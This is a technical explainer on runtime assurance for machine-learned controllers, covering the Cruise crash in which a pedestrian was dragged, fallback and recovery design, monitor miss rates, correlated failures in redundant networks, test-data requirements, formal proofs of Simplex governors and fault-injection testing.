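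After the light turned green, a pedestrian began to cross on the far side of the junction, against the signal. She walked across the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Cruise car accelerated the whole time she was in its lane, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because a learned model predicted that she would be clear before the car arrived. That prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to react to anything unexpected.

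| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.41 | The Cruise software predicts a collision |
| −0.3 | The software correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software commands steering and braking |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph; the software records a side impact |
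| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | The software detects wheel slip and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

According to Koopman's account of an analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired, the Cruise car would have avoided the woman completely if it had started braking when she entered its lane. The car took another half second to send the braking command, and by then it was too late to avoid her. Exponent's finding contradicts Cruise's statement that its car "unavoidably" struck her.

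The car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. The pull-over could have continued for up to 100 feet, but her body made a wheel slip, and the software responded by stopping the car. The software never recognised that someone was underneath.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes how the software chose a fallback after a collision. It considered who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Often the car would pull over out of traffic, and sometimes it would stay where it was. In the collision that led to the recall, the software classed a frontal impact as a lateral one and chose to pull over. A map error contributed to that choice by keeping the software from recognising that the car was already in the outermost lane.

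The software therefore chose its fallback using a classification that relied on the same tracking that had just failed. The woman was so close that the car's body hid much of her from its lidar, and the software identified her only intermittently. The fallback depended on perception working within a fraction of a second of a crash, even though a fallback is supposed to protect people when perception is unreliable.

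The car could have stayed still without determining where the impact was. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone who might be underneath. He also notes that a "minimal risk condition", the industry's name for the stable stop the car was trying to reach, does not guarantee that the risk is minimal.

Waiting would have done little harm. Remote staff connected to the car within 5 seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. They could see and hear what had happened. If the car had held its brakes for a few more seconds, they could have told it to stay.

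Cruise chose this design because its stationary cars had blocked traffic and emergency vehicles in the city, which drew heavy criticism. Staying put can also be dangerous, for example on a railway crossing. But designers can make it the default after a collision and require positive evidence that nobody is in the way before the car moves. That evidence can come from sensors that cover the ground around and under the car, or from a person who has looked at the pictures. Remote staff can make mistakes too, as one did with the school bus in Austin, so their approval should not override a sensor that detects someone.

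Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. It reported that the car would have remained stationary with the updated software. Cruise did not explain whether it had changed the default or only improved the classification of impacts. Improving the classification alone would make this mistake rarer, but the fallback would still depend on classifying the impact correctly.

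California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had not told regulators about the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials. It found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead officials, since its staff had played or tried to play the full video, but they never pointed out the dragging. Koopman cautions that the investigation reports probably show Cruise in the best possible light.

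### How long to wait for a recovery

Once a fallback has taken over, the governor must determine whether to return control. Neural Simplex sets a stricter limit for returning control than for taking it away, which keeps the two controllers from alternating rapidly. The stopping rule must also account for deceleration building up from zero each time the fallback brakes. If deceleration increases by 5 m/s² per second, a fallback that lasts 0.1 seconds reaches only 0.5 m/s² before the governor releases the brakes.

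LeClair and colleagues list several ways to end an aircraft recovery. The autopilot can keep flying until the pilot disengages it, it can return control immediately, or the system can restore the arrangement that was in place before the recovery. Returning control immediately suits a pilot who was distracted but not one who is still unconscious.

The opposite policy, keeping the fallback in control until a person intervenes, is a problem when the learned controller could have recovered on its own. Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, studied this with a simulated spacecraft. Its learned controller infers from the craft's movements that an actuator is faulty, such as one that pushes the wrong way, and adapts. Within the range of faults used in training, it recovered in 97.8 percent of cases with reversed actuators and 94.4 percent of cases with actuators that were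 too strong or too weak. A conventional controller that did not account for faults recovered in none.

An adapting controller needs time to learn what has gone wrong, and it may perform badly until then. Shojaei found that a governor which switched permanently to a safe hold could suppress even a capable controller, and proposed a recovery-deadline certificate, which gives the controller a limited time to recover before the fallback takes over. With the certificate, the controller remained 94.5 percent autonomous, and the governor still caught cases where the controller was not recovering.

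The certificate uses split conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past results into a limit with a known error rate. In its standard form, designers could set a deadline as follows:

1. Run the controller on n simulated faults and record how long each recovery takes.
2. Choose α, the acceptable chance of interrupting a recovery that would have succeeded.
3. Sort the times from shortest to longest and take the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

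With 99 recoveries and α = 0.05, the deadline is the 95th shortest time. If a new recovery comes from the same mix of conditions, it has at least a 95 percent chance of finishing by then. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution of recovery times.

That guarantee limits false alarms, but it doesn't establish that waiting is safe. Suppose a spacecraft's battery will run out in 10 minutes because its solar panels face away from the Sun, and the fallback needs 3 minutes to turn the spacecraft around. The governor can wait 7 minutes at most. If the statistical deadline is 8 minutes, the governor has to intervene at 7, even though this will interrupt some recoveries. The guarantee also fails for faults outside the range used in training, where even a retrained version of Shojaei's controller recovered only 57 to 67 percent of the time.

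### When the fallback is safe but the mission fails

A fallback can keep a vehicle from crashing and still leave it unable to finish its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) extends the governor's envelope to cover the whole journey. The vehicle has to pass certain checkpoints, keep out of restricted areas and reach its goal on limited fuel.

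At each step, the governor simulates the planner's command several steps ahead. It accepts the command only if every predicted state is safe for driving and the mission can still succeed. Otherwise the fallback keeps the vehicle in its lane and slows it down.

Tsai and Hariri used fault injection in a simple driving simulator to make the planner skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or waste its budget. Each system had 108 runs:

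| System | Missions completed | Mission faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| No governor | 44% | 0% |
| Simplex governor, driving safety only | 44% | 0% |
| Mission rules checked in the present state only | 44% | 41% |
| Mission rules checked several steps ahead | 73% | 59% |

The governor that checked only the present state detected many of the faults, but the system completed no more missions with it than with no governor. By the time a rule was broken, the fallback could no longer repair the damage.

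With a prediction horizon of one step, the vehicle completed 52 percent of its missions and the fallback took over about 17 times per run. With four steps, it completed 72 percent with about 5 interventions per run, and longer horizons added almost nothing. Unlike a wider safety margin, predicting further ahead can therefore reduce the number of interventions, because it prevents situations that would need repeated correction.

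The effect on false alarms is less clear. In runs without faults, the governor wrongly rejected 1 percent of acceptable commands at one step, 11 percent at six steps and 2 percent at eight. The success rates in this test are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests very few runs at each setting.

Tsai and Hariri also examined 30 runs in which the vehicle failed despite the full governor, and the fallback had taken over in all 30. The governor had detected the mission fault late or not at all in 9 runs, but 24 involved a breach of the driving-safety limits, and 21 took place in dense traffic. The fallback slowed the vehicle in its lane, which could not get it out of a closing gap or back to a checkpoint it had passed. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the fallback needs to be better able to recover, including by planning a new route.

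## Estimating how often a wrong output still gets through

Monitors miss some errors, and fallbacks sometimes fail. To judge whether a governor is good enough, designers have to estimate how often the system still does harm with the governor in place.

Write r for the chance that the learned component produces a dangerous wrong output in a given encounter, m for the chance that the monitor misses such an output, and f for the chance that the fallback fails to prevent harm after the monitor has caught one. Then

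chance of harm = r × m + r × (1 − m) × f.

Suppose the driverless car's classifier makes one dangerous error in every 10,000 encounters with a pedestrian, and the monitor misses 1 percent of those errors. The misses cause harm in 1 encounter in a million. If the fallback also fails in 2 percent of the cases the monitor catches, perhaps because the pedestrian is already too close, those failures add almost 2 in a million. A perfect monitor would only reduce the total from about 3 in a million to 2.

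The formula leaves out harm that the governor causes by intervening needlessly. If it brakes without reason once in 1,000 encounters, and one in 10,000 of those stops leads to a rear-end collision, needless braking adds 0.1 collisions per million encounters.

### Why the monitor's average accuracy is the wrong figure

The miss rate m is the conditional probability that the monitor misses an error by the learned component, given that the error is dangerous. It may be much higher than the monitor's average miss rate. Suppose a monitor catches 985 of a classifier's 1,000 errors in a test, so it misses 1.5 percent. If only 20 of those errors were dangerous and the monitor caught 10 of them, m is 50 percent.

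Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, measured something similar with networks that read handwritten digits. They accepted a digit only if two networks agreed on it. Two of their networks were wrong on 0.42 and 0.49 percent of 10,000 test images. If the errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 0.002 percent of the images, but they gave the same wrong digit on 0.21 percent. The second network was right more than 99.5 percent of the time, but as a monitor it missed half of the first network's errors.

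A third network, with a simpler design, was wrong on 1.6 percent of the images. As a check on the first network, it missed 45 percent of the errors, about as many as the more accurate checker did. But it disagreed with the first network much more often and would have caused over three times as many refusals.

The miss rate m also depends on the conditions in which the system operates. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a network's error rate by weighting each input by how often it occurs in operation, and m needs the same weighting. If a monitor misses 1 percent of dangerous errors by day and 20 percent at dusk, a test in which 5 percent of the dangerous errors occur at dusk gives a miss rate of about 2 percent. If half of the dangerous errors on the road occur at dusk, the miss rate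 in operation is 10.5 percent.

### One cause that defeats both

In the first example, 1 dangerous error in a million got past the monitor. Now suppose that 5 percent of the dangerous errors come from a common cause, such as fog, that always defeats the monitor too. The monitor still misses 1 percent of the rest. Per million encounters, there are 100 dangerous errors:

- Of the 5 with the common cause, the monitor misses all 5.
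- Of the other 95, it misses 0.95 on average.

About 6 in a million now get through. If the designers made the monitor ten times better at catching the other errors, the figure would fall only to 5.1. Removing half of the common causes would bring it down to about 3.5.

Using separate sensors removes some common causes of failure, but not all. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that software can freeze or delay sensor data before the system combines it. A calibration fault can also shift the measured positions of objects while every sensor appears to be working normally.

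The logic that determines when a monitor's alarm takes effect can also be a common cause of failure. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines on a flight from Hong Kong to London in 2005 and landed safely in Amsterdam. The tanks feeding those engines were empty, although others held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever seemed healthier. The one in use could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer suppressed its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The same mistaken assessment of the computers' health therefore kept a faulty one in use and blocked the alarm.

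### Separate designs that fail together

Two components can also fail together without sharing any part, because some situations are hard for both. Suppose 10 percent of encounters are hard, and each component fails in 1 percent of the hard ones and none of the easy ones. Each then fails in 1 in 1,000 encounters overall. Even if their failures are independent within the hard encounters, both fail in 10% × 1% × 1% of all encounters, or 10 in a million. That is ten times the 1 in a million obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

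In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of ordinary software fail independently. They had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program separately, ran all the versions on a million test cases, and found that the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). Two or more programs failed on the same test case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were difficult or ambiguous.

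Combining programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. If the programs had failed independently at the same average rate, it would have fallen below 1.

For neural networks, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a simple approximation. If two networks each fail with a small probability p, and the correlation between their failures is ρ, then

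chance that both fail ≈ ρ × p + p².

A correlation of 0 means the failures are independent, and 1 means that the networks always fail together. With p at 1 in 1,000, the effect is:

| Correlation | Both fail, per million | Improvement over one network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 times |
| 0.01 | 11 | 91 times |
| 0.6 | 601 | 1.7 times |

Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations near the bottom of this table. They trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters or pictures of animals and machines. Pairs trained on the same data had correlations of 0.71 to 0.74. Using separate training data lowered this to 0.57–0.66, and changing the networks' structure made almost no difference. The team could train networks to have uncorrelated errors, but this made the individual networks less accurate. Giving each network a different view of the same object worked better, but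 not well enough to treat the failures as independent.

The correlation was highest, close to 1, on the images where the networks were most confident. A few wrong reference labels in the test data would produce the same pattern, because both networks would then count as wrong. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about designing a governor that uses agreement between two confident networks as strong evidence.

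These were toy tasks, and the networks were wrong on 9 to 34 percent of the images. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) ran five object detectors on 2,000 images of simulated driving scenes, which are closer to the car's problem. They counted missed, misplaced, mislabelled and phantom objects. The first detector was wrong on 19.4 percent of objects, the first and second were both wrong on 9.6 percent, and all five were wrong on 4.4 percent. If all five had made errors independently at the first one's rate, they would all have been wrong on about 0.03 percent.

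The choice of detectors mattered as much as the number of detectors. Two detectors from the same family, YOLO, shared errors on 15.6 percent of objects, while the best pair of unrelated designs shared errors on 7.1 percent.

A governor that refused an output whenever any of the five detectors disagreed would catch every error except those all five shared. But all five were right about only 63 percent of objects, so the governor would refuse roughly a third of them. A majority vote avoids most of these refusals but lets through errors that most detectors share. Majority votes among language models also let shared errors through. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but a majority vote got only 84.3 percent right, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. Models that got a question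 wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time.

### A simple channel that may be perfect

Since designers cannot safely multiply two failure rates, Littlewood and Rushby propose multiplying a different pair of numbers. They started from the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, which has two channels that can each shut down the reactor. The main channel, A, has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. Its target was at most one failure per 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the reactor needs to shut down. The backup channel, B, is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

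Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates. They multiply the chance that A fails on a demand by the chance that B is imperfect. The argument has five steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect channel never fails, so this can happen only if B is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst, which is that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
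4. The chance of a system failure is then at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
5. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, the same on every demand. Knowing it does not change the chance that A fails on this one, so designers can multiply the two chances.

The last step makes this more defensible than multiplying two failure rates. If A fails on a demand, that demand is probably a hard one, so B is more likely to fail on it too. But whether B's design is perfect does not depend on how hard the demand is. The drawback is the pessimistic third step, which gives no credit for a backup that has a fault but usually works.

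Nobody knows either number exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. If A fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby put such doubts, along with other common causes, into a separate term C:

chance of system failure ≤ C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

With values they consider plausible and conservative, this comes to 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01, or 2 in 100,000. The first term, for common causes, is half of the total. If the assessor could justify 1 in 10,000 for each channel, the product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors claim no less than 1 in 100,000 for common causes.

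For a system with a monitor, the corresponding formula is

rate of undetected failures ≤ M + (failure rate of the monitored component) × P(monitor is imperfect),

where M is the rate of failures due to anything the two share, such as a sensor. In the car, with 1 dangerous error per 10,000 encounters and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the monitor is imperfect, the product is only 0.1 in a million. If 5 percent of the dangerous errors come from shared causes, M is 5 in a million, so almost all of the remaining risk is in M.

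### What the claim of perfection needs

To claim that a monitor has only a small chance of being imperfect, designers need a precise specification that captures the safety property, a proof that the monitor's software meets it, and tests without a single failure. One failure refutes the claim, and the designers then have to replace the monitor. Littlewood and Rushby consider a probability of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for such a monitor. They also acknowledge that nobody has experience of assigning these probabilities, which is a serious weakness because the method depends on them.

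In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues return to the assessor's linked beliefs, which the five-step argument does not remove. Littlewood and Rushby describe an alternative, which is to multiply the claims and add the doubts. If an assessor is 95 percent sure that A fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90 percent sure that B's chance of imperfection is below 1 in 10,000, the assessor can be at least 85 percent sure that the system's failure rate is below 1 in 100 million. This works even if the beliefs are linked, but 15 percent is a lot of doubt for a safety claim.

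A more basic objection is that a monitor can work as specified but check the wrong property. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in May 1997. A monitor designed to detect faulty data on an electronic connection treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as implausible. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the monitor, working as specified, triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instrument displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that designers must use a failure rate to measure how well the monitored property matches the real danger, because the match varies from one situation to another.

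This greatly limits how well the argument applies to classifiers. Engineers can prove that software blocks every label with a confidence below 0.9, but a false "empty road" with a confidence of 0.99 still gets through. That miss counts toward m, which engineers have to measure. The argument applies better when the governor enforces a limit such as the stopping rule, using distances from a sensor whose failures engineers count separately.

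The assumption that a monitor may be perfect is least plausible when the monitor is learned. Bensalem and colleagues argue that failures of machine-learning models are so easy to find that nobody can consider such a model possibly perfect. A second neural network may be a useful monitor, but designers have to treat it as another component with a failure rate.

### When training makes the monitor less effective

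A monitor's miss rate depends on which errors the learned component makes, so it can change when developers improve the component. Halving the component's dangerous errors therefore may not halve the number that get past the monitor. For this reason, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, describe safety estimates that reuse the earlier miss rate as "illusory".

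The researchers tested the idea in the CARLA simulator. A neural network drove the car, and the monitor, a conventional program, detected obstacles with lidar and braked. They saved five versions of the network at successive stages of training and ran each one through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor. They then replayed every crash with the monitor active for the last two seconds and counted how many it prevented. The table compares the second version with the fifth.

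| Traffic | Crashes per km, no monitor | Crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

The extra training made the network a safer driver on its own, but the car with its monitor crashed more often than before in all four conditions. The network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor would have prevented, and the monitor failed to prevent a larger share of those that remained. Averaged over the four conditions, crashes with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. Reusing the earlier miss rate would have led to a prediction that they would fall to 0.107.

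Training makes the car safer only if the network's own crash rate falls by a larger factor than the monitor's miss rate rises. In normal traffic, the network's crash rate fell by 42 percent, while the monitor's miss rate rose from 24 to 43 percent. The car did not become safer, because the miss rate would have had to stay below 41 percent.

The result does not mean that training is usually harmful. The fifth version with the monitor was still safer than the first version with it, and the monitor helped every version. The simulated car was also extremely immature, crashing at least once every few kilometres without the monitor, and the experiment did not allow for crashes caused by the monitor itself. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen and make no claim about how common it is. Because it can happen, they conclude that engineers have to reassess the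 component and its monitor together after every change to the component.

### How much failure-free testing a claim needs

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each encounter. The chance that it gets through N independent encounters without failing is (1 − p)^N. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than p, testers need N large enough to make this chance 5 percent or less. For small p, that gives

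N ≥ −ln(0.05) / p, or about 3 / p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free encounters, 95% confidence | Failure-free encounters, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 6 in a million | 500,000 | 770,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million |

Showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in a million takes 3 million encounters if no failures occur, and about 4.7 million if one does. Successive pictures of one pedestrian count as a single encounter. The encounters must occur in the same proportions as in real operation, and testers need a reliable way to recognise a failure. Littlewood and Rushby consider this kind of testing feasible down to a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000.

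Gottschalk and colleagues start from German figures for 2019, which amount to one road death per 250 million kilometres driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless car's death rate is no higher, its developers would need about 750 million kilometres of driving without a death.

Testing two components separately requires evidence of both how often each fails and how correlated their failures are. If the failures were independent, each component would need a failure rate of only 1 in 1,000 for a combined rate of 1 in a million. Testers could show that with about 3,700 failure-free encounters for each, allowing for the chance of being wrong about either. But they would also have to show that the correlation between the failures is no more than about 1 in 1,000. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes roughly as much data as testing the whole system, which is around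 3 million encounters here.

Measuring the miss rate directly leads to the same total. To show with 95 percent confidence that a monitor misses no more than 1 percent of dangerous errors, testers need to see it catch about 300 such errors without missing any. If the classifier makes one dangerous error in every 10,000 encounters, collecting 300 takes about 3 million encounters. Testers can create errors artificially to save time, but the measured miss rate is then valid only if the artificial errors are as hard to catch as the real ones.

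The National Academies note that any estimated error rate for a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs depends on the assumption that the unfamiliar examples used in testing represent those the system will receive later. Nobody can check that assumption before the system is in use.

Retraining the classifier restarts the count, because the earlier encounters are evidence about the old version's errors. If each test car meets 50 pedestrians a day, 3 million encounters take 60,000 car-days. A company that updated its classifier every month would need 2,000 cars on the road every day to finish testing one version before replacing it.

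## Verifying and testing the governor

A governor adds software that can have its own faults. Luckcuck raises this objection to his own method, writing that using an ordinary software monitor "just shifts the burden of verification" from the autonomous system to the monitor, which is probably simpler but poses similar problems. He therefore recommends writing the envelope in a formal language and enforcing it with software that engineers can verify directly.

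### How far this answers the objection

Engineers can prove that a program calculates a limit such as the stopping rule correctly for every possible input, because the rule needs only a speed, a distance and two constants. They can't do this for a pedestrian classifier, because nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) makes a similar case for aircraft. DO-178C, the established standard for airborne software, requires developers to show that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. They trace the code to the requirements and check that their tests have exercised all of it. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) explains why neither check works for a neural network. No weight or line of code corresponds to a particular requirement, and a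 few tests can exercise all the code without revealing unwanted behaviour. A governor made of conventional software can pass both checks.

The answer is weaker when the monitor has to judge what a camera shows. Cofer warns that engineers may be unable to build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. If the monitor is an autoencoder that detects unfamiliar pictures, engineers have to verify that neural network instead of the original one.

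Luckcuck also describes a formal specification of the envelope as "unambiguous and provably correct", which goes too far. Engineers can prove that a specification agrees with other mathematical statements, such as a model of how the car moves, but not that the brakes will deliver 6 m/s² on a wet road. Luckcuck himself distinguishes verification, checking that a product meets its specification, from validation, checking that it is the right product for its purpose. A proof contributes only to verification, and a product that meets its specification can still be wrong for its purpose, like the Airbus monitor that blanked the pilots' displays during a stall.

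Engineers can check some of the model's assumptions while the system runs. Luckcuck cites a vehicle whose designers had proved, using a model of its surroundings, that it would keep a safe distance. In operation, a monitor compares the real surroundings with the model, and the vehicle makes a safe stop if they differ. The driverless car could measure its deceleration whenever it brakes and lower its speed limit if the brakes deliver less than 6 m/s². These checks detect only the differences that someone thought to measure.

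### What a proof assumes and shows

Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, prove a general theorem about the Simplex architecture. They work at NASA and used PVS, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Write S for the safety property, M for the condition that the monitor checks, and G for a condition from which the fallback can keep the system safe. To apply the theorem, engineers have to prove three things about their own system:

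1. At the start, S is true, and so is at least one of M and G.
2. Whenever the learned controller runs under the monitor from a safe state, S stays true. If M has become false by the time of a check, G is true.
3. From any state where G is true, the fallback keeps S true for as long as it runs.

S is therefore always true. The theorem allows for a monitor that checks at intervals instead of continuously, and engineers have to specify when the learned controller gets control back.

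Slagel and colleagues apply this to a vehicle that starts from rest and must not come too close to a wall. In the proof, they treat the learned controller as a black box and assume only that it never accelerates harder than a known limit. Suppose the vehicle may use 60 metres of road and can accelerate or brake at up to 6 m/s². G then means that the vehicle is in the first 30 metres and moving no faster than √(6 × 60), or about 19 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 30 metres, so the vehicle stops within the 60 metres.

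While working on the proof, the team discovered that the proof needed a limit on the time between checks. In this example the limit is √(60/6), or 3.2 seconds. A vehicle that accelerates from rest as hard as it can for that long travels exactly 30 metres and reaches 19 m/s. With a longer interval, the vehicle could, before the first check, pass the last point where braking still works. Once the vehicle is moving, the monitor has to trigger earlier to allow for the distance and speed the vehicle could gain before the next check.

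In the model, the brakes reach full force immediately, the measurements are exact and the wall doesn't move. Engineers can add brake delays and sensor errors to the model, but they then have to prove the three conditions again.

Bb-Simplex, the barrier-certificate design that its developers tried on a simulated microgrid, uses a formula to prove that the fallback is safe. For a car, the formula could be the margin

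h = d − v²/(2a),

where d is the distance to an obstacle, v is the speed and a is the assumed deceleration. The car can stop in time if h is at least zero when it starts to brake. If it actually brakes at a rate r, then d shrinks by v metres every second and the braking distance shrinks by v × r/a, so

rate of change of h = v × (r/a − 1).

If the car's actual braking deceleration r is at least the assumed deceleration a, the margin never shrinks, which proves that the fallback works. If the designers assumed 6 m/s² and the wet road allows only 3 m/s², a car braking from 24 m/s loses about 11 metres of margin in the first second. The algebra is still correct, but the proof does not apply to this car because r is less than a.

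Bb-Simplex also uses the same formula to determine when to switch. It estimates how far h could fall before the next check with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a change from its current rate, and adds a bound on the estimate's error. If the car is accelerating at 2 m/s² from 24 m/s, h falls at 32 metres per second, or 3.2 metres in a tenth of a second. The exact drop is 3.213 metres, so without the error bound the governor could switch slightly too late.

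### Fault injection

Engineers also have to test whether the real software and hardware behave like the model. They would learn little by waiting for the classifier to make a dangerous error, so they use fault injection, which means deliberately feeding wrong outputs into the system to see whether the governor contains them. A thorough procedure looks like this:

1. List the wrong outputs that could cause harm, including labels that are missing, false, late or unstable.
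2. Insert each one at the point where it leaves the learned component, before any other component reads it. A label inserted further along could miss an indirect route, such as the one through Uber's tracking software.
3. Run each scenario with no injected error, to count false alarms and confirm that the system can do its job.
4. Run it with the error and without the governor, in a simulator or with dummies, to find out whether the error causes harm.
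5. Run it with both. Record when the monitor triggered, which fallback it chose, how close the system came to harm and whether it completed its task.
6. Vary the error's size, timing and duration until the governor fails.
7. Inject faults into the governor itself. Freeze its sensor, delay its messages, stop its program, and feed the same false reading to both the governor and the learned component.

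Testers sometimes skip the run without the governor, which can make the results misleading. Suppose 1,000 injected errors have these outcomes:

| Without the governor | With the governor | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | No harm | 390 |
| Harm | Harm | 10 |
| No harm | No harm | 597 |
| No harm | Harm | 3 |

The governed system avoided harm in 98.7 percent of runs, but most of the errors in those runs would have been harmless even without the governor. The governor prevented 390 of the 400 harmful outcomes that would otherwise have occurred, or 97.5 percent, and caused 3 new ones.

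Varying the size of the error is equally important. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, studied a simulated robot that keeps retraining its skills. A detector restores the previous version of a skill if performance falls by more than 15 percent. To test the detector, the researchers added random noise to the weights of the skill networks:

| Noise level | Average loss of performance, by training run | Detector triggered |
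|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 of 12 tests |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | At most 13% | 0 of 48 tests |
| 0.35 | 11% to 22% | 5 of 12 tests |
| 0.5 | 18% to 28% | 11 of 12 tests |

The detector lets through bad updates that cause smaller losses, as its threshold implies. Testing only at the highest noise level, where it caught 92 percent of bad updates, would not have shown this.

The same researchers also injected 12 bad updates, made by adding noise, while the robot was learning. The detector caught nine, and all three misses occurred in one of the four training runs, so the 12 results were not independent. A second safeguard, which evaluated each update before release, rejected all 12, but Qin and colleagues note that they had added enough noise to make this almost certain. It also rejected 22.5 percent of the updates without added noise, which is a more informative result.

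Simple simulators can be adequate for some of this work. Luckcuck cites a study in which a low-fidelity simulation could reproduce all but one of 33 software bugs that had appeared in a robot's field test. But reproducing a known bug is easier than finding an unknown one, and a crude simulator is a poor source of realistic camera errors.

### The taxiing demonstration

Testers can also introduce a defect when training the learned component, so that the component produces its own errors. Cofer describes a 2020 demonstration of this kind, in which a neural network helped steer a taxiing aircraft. Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, built the governor with three research partners on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. DARPA, the US military's research agency, supported the work.

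The network used camera pictures to estimate the position of the runway or taxiway centreline. The governor had to keep the aircraft on the paved surface and avoid unnecessary stops on the runway. It had four monitors:

| Monitor | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Tracks sideways position from GPS velocity | Preferred |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline by conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is missing or less accurate; also corrects the GPS position |
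| Inertial | Tracks sideways position from measured acceleration | When the GPS and vision monitors are both unavailable |
| Network confidence | Checks whether the picture resembles the training data | To allow recovery after slowing or halting |

One program selected the monitor with the most confident position estimate, and another commanded the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate, which helped avoid needless halts.

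The team created the defect by training the network only on morning pictures and running it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe, as they did when the team trained the network on afternoon pictures and ran it at noon.

Errors from a badly trained network are more realistic than false positions inserted by hand. But Cofer does not report the number of runs, misses or false alarms, so the result shows only that the mechanism can work. The defect was also easy for the governor to catch, because a change in daylight does not affect GPS. Glare while GPS was unavailable would have been a harder test, since the network and the vision monitor both depend on a camera.

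By 2023, the project had moved to collision avoidance in flight. Cofer describes a network and a conventional backup planner that each propose a path around another aircraft. The governor predicts where each path leads and selects one. The tests again included a deliberately defective network. Cofer and two colleagues also analysed the collision-avoidance network with a formal tool. They confirmed that it always turned away from an aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but found that it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Testers can use a failure like this as a test scenario for the governor.

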